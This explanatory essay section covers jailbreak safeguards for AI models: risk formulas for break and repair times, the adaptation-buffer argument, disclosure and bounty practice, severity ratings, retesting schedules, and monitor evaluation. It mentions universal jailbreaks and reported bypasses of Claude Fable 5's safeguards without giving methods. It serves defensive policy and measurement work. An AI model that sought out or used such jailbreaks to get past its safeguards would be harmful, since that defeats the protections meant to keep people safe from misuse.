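Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working entirely. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, because novices needed time to make progress. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would act in time. The three-month result depends on the inputs, and they describe the one-month figure as arbitrary. They leave open how to handle harms that take only days.

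They acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false and that its inputs are highly uncertain. A developer can choose cautious values, but if these are too cautious, the model will produce repeated false alarms. One doubtful assumption is that a public jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. An easy method might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. The game that Chen and colleagues studied offers some support for the assumption, since most of the players who reused attacks had already been attacking.

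A more basic objection is that putting a confident number on the risk of catastrophe is not feasible. Anthropic took this view in its 2025 report, so it adopted a largely qualitative standard: identify the likeliest paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. Clymer and colleagues answer that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. That is easier to accept when the model is used for comparisons, such as whether faster repair would reduce risk more than stricter account checks, than when it is used to estimate the absolute level of risk, because an expert's guess at *a* or *D* could be wrong by a factor of ten.

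### The adaptation buffer

The delay a safeguard provides also gives defenders time to prepare. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that making the most of this adaptation buffer is a better strategy than trying to stop a dangerous capability from ever spreading.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between the most advanced AI at any moment and a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments may be able to track the most advanced systems, because training them takes enormous computing clusters. But the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly, and within a couple of years a high-end gaming chip may be enough. Keeping that ability from everyone indefinitely would require controls that grew more intrusive and less effective over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's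 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even nuclear nonproliferation, which could rely on controlling enriched uranium, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying a capability's spread for a limited time, and forecasting the capability earlier. If defenders in the worked example foresaw a capability three months before the closed model's release, they would have nine months to prepare instead of six. They could use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help infrastructure operators improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a similar approach, reducing the harm a capability causes once it has spread to a given extent. In the safety case's formula, such measures lower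 *D* or *p*(*t*) without changing the safeguard.

Some people argue that restricting the best models is enough, because defenders can use them against attacks by weaker models. Toner accepts that this can work in some cases but sees it as one part of preparing, since someone still has to turn the models into defenses that people use. Readers of the essay objected that slowing AI development itself would be better, and that the spread of a capability may be impossible to reverse. Toner supports limited delays and concedes that if progress is very fast, the buffer may be too short to prevent a catastrophe.

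Whether defenders use the buffer in time is a separate question, for which Commey gives a formula. Suppose selected defenders get a model at once, the public gets it after a time *τ*, defenders put protection in place at rate *μ*, and adversaries find a substitute at rate *λ*. The chance that a defender is protected before either the adversaries or the public have the capability is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

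If the window is six months and adversaries need six months on average to find a substitute, a defender who needs three months on average has about a 63% chance of being ready in time, and one who needs a year has about a 26% chance. In Commey's own example, defenders need two years and adversaries three months, so a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. Commey adds that restricting a model can delay small organizations more than the sophisticated criminals the restriction is meant to stop, because those criminals have other ways to get a comparable model.

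### What a provider should measure and publish

For each way around a safeguard, a provider should record when the method appeared, when the provider learned of it and when the fix took effect. Those dates give the break and repair times and show whether a delay came from detection or repair. The average break time should also account for safeguards that nobody has broken yet, because leaving them out would make it look too short. An early cutoff may have shortened the apparent lives of recent ransomware strains in a similar way.

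Providers should publish how many hours testers spent looking for jailbreaks, as well as how many they found. Five jailbreaks found in 100 hours suggest a much weaker safeguard than five found in 10,000 hours, and a company that publishes only the count has a reason to stop looking for more. The hours should include those of testers who found none. Providers should also report what share of their traffic each safeguard covered, which would have revealed the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

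Breaks also need a severity rating. Claude Fable 5 had been out for three days when the US government acted on a reported bypass, and the fix took up to 18 more. The formula gives a coverage of 14% for those numbers, which would be far too low if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic maintains. Anthropic's draft severity scale runs from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, proposes also rating a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth can change the break time considerably. CNAS reports that AISI needed hours to jailbreak Fable 5 in a single exchange and days to extend the method to agentic work.

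Little of this information is public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call for an independent clearinghouse that would publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. They report that the main bounty programs at Anthropic and OpenAI require participants to keep jailbreaks secret, in Anthropic's case even after it has fixed them. Anthropic's newer program for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in the field and would benefit from better disclosure terms, but their proposal addresses the objection that publishing a jailbreak helps criminals, because the details would stay private until the developer had time to fix it.

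Providers also can't record breaks that nobody is able to report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies offered no channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Even when a company has a reporting address, a report may get no human reply. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025 and received only an automated response.

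### When to test again

If a provider learns of breaks only through its own tests, the time between tests limits how well the safeguard can work. With a test every *K* days that finds any open break, and a fix on the same day, the safeguard holds for a share of the time equal to

(*B* / *K*) × (1 − e^(−*K*/*B*))

If a safeguard takes 20 days to break on average, it is effective 84% of the time with weekly tests, 52% with monthly tests and 22% with quarterly tests. Real tests miss some breaks, which lowers these figures, while outside reports of breaks raise them. The differences strongly support the continuous testing that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

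Published schedules are slower. In 2025 Anthropic planned to reassess its safeguards at least once a year and to act on significant changes within 30 days. Even those 30 days are longer than a whole cycle of break and repair in the example. Its newer risk reports are due every three to six months, and it has proposed a legal requirement for one at least every six months. At that pace, an open model could match a safeguarded capability before the next report on the safeguards came out. CNAS wants American officials to meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

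Whatever the schedule, testers should retest a safeguard after a new model, a new product or form of access, a published attack on a similar system, or signs that criminals pay more for jailbreaks than the company's bounty does. They should also retest after the provider improves the safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a classifier after launch to block fewer harmless requests, then checked that it still generally caught harmful ones. Testers should also vary their attacks, since AISI showed in November 2026 that the choice of attacks can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading.

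Once a comparable open-weight model is released, determined misusers have an alternative. The provider then needs a different test, one that measures whether the safeguard still stops enough casual misuse to justify blocking legitimate work.
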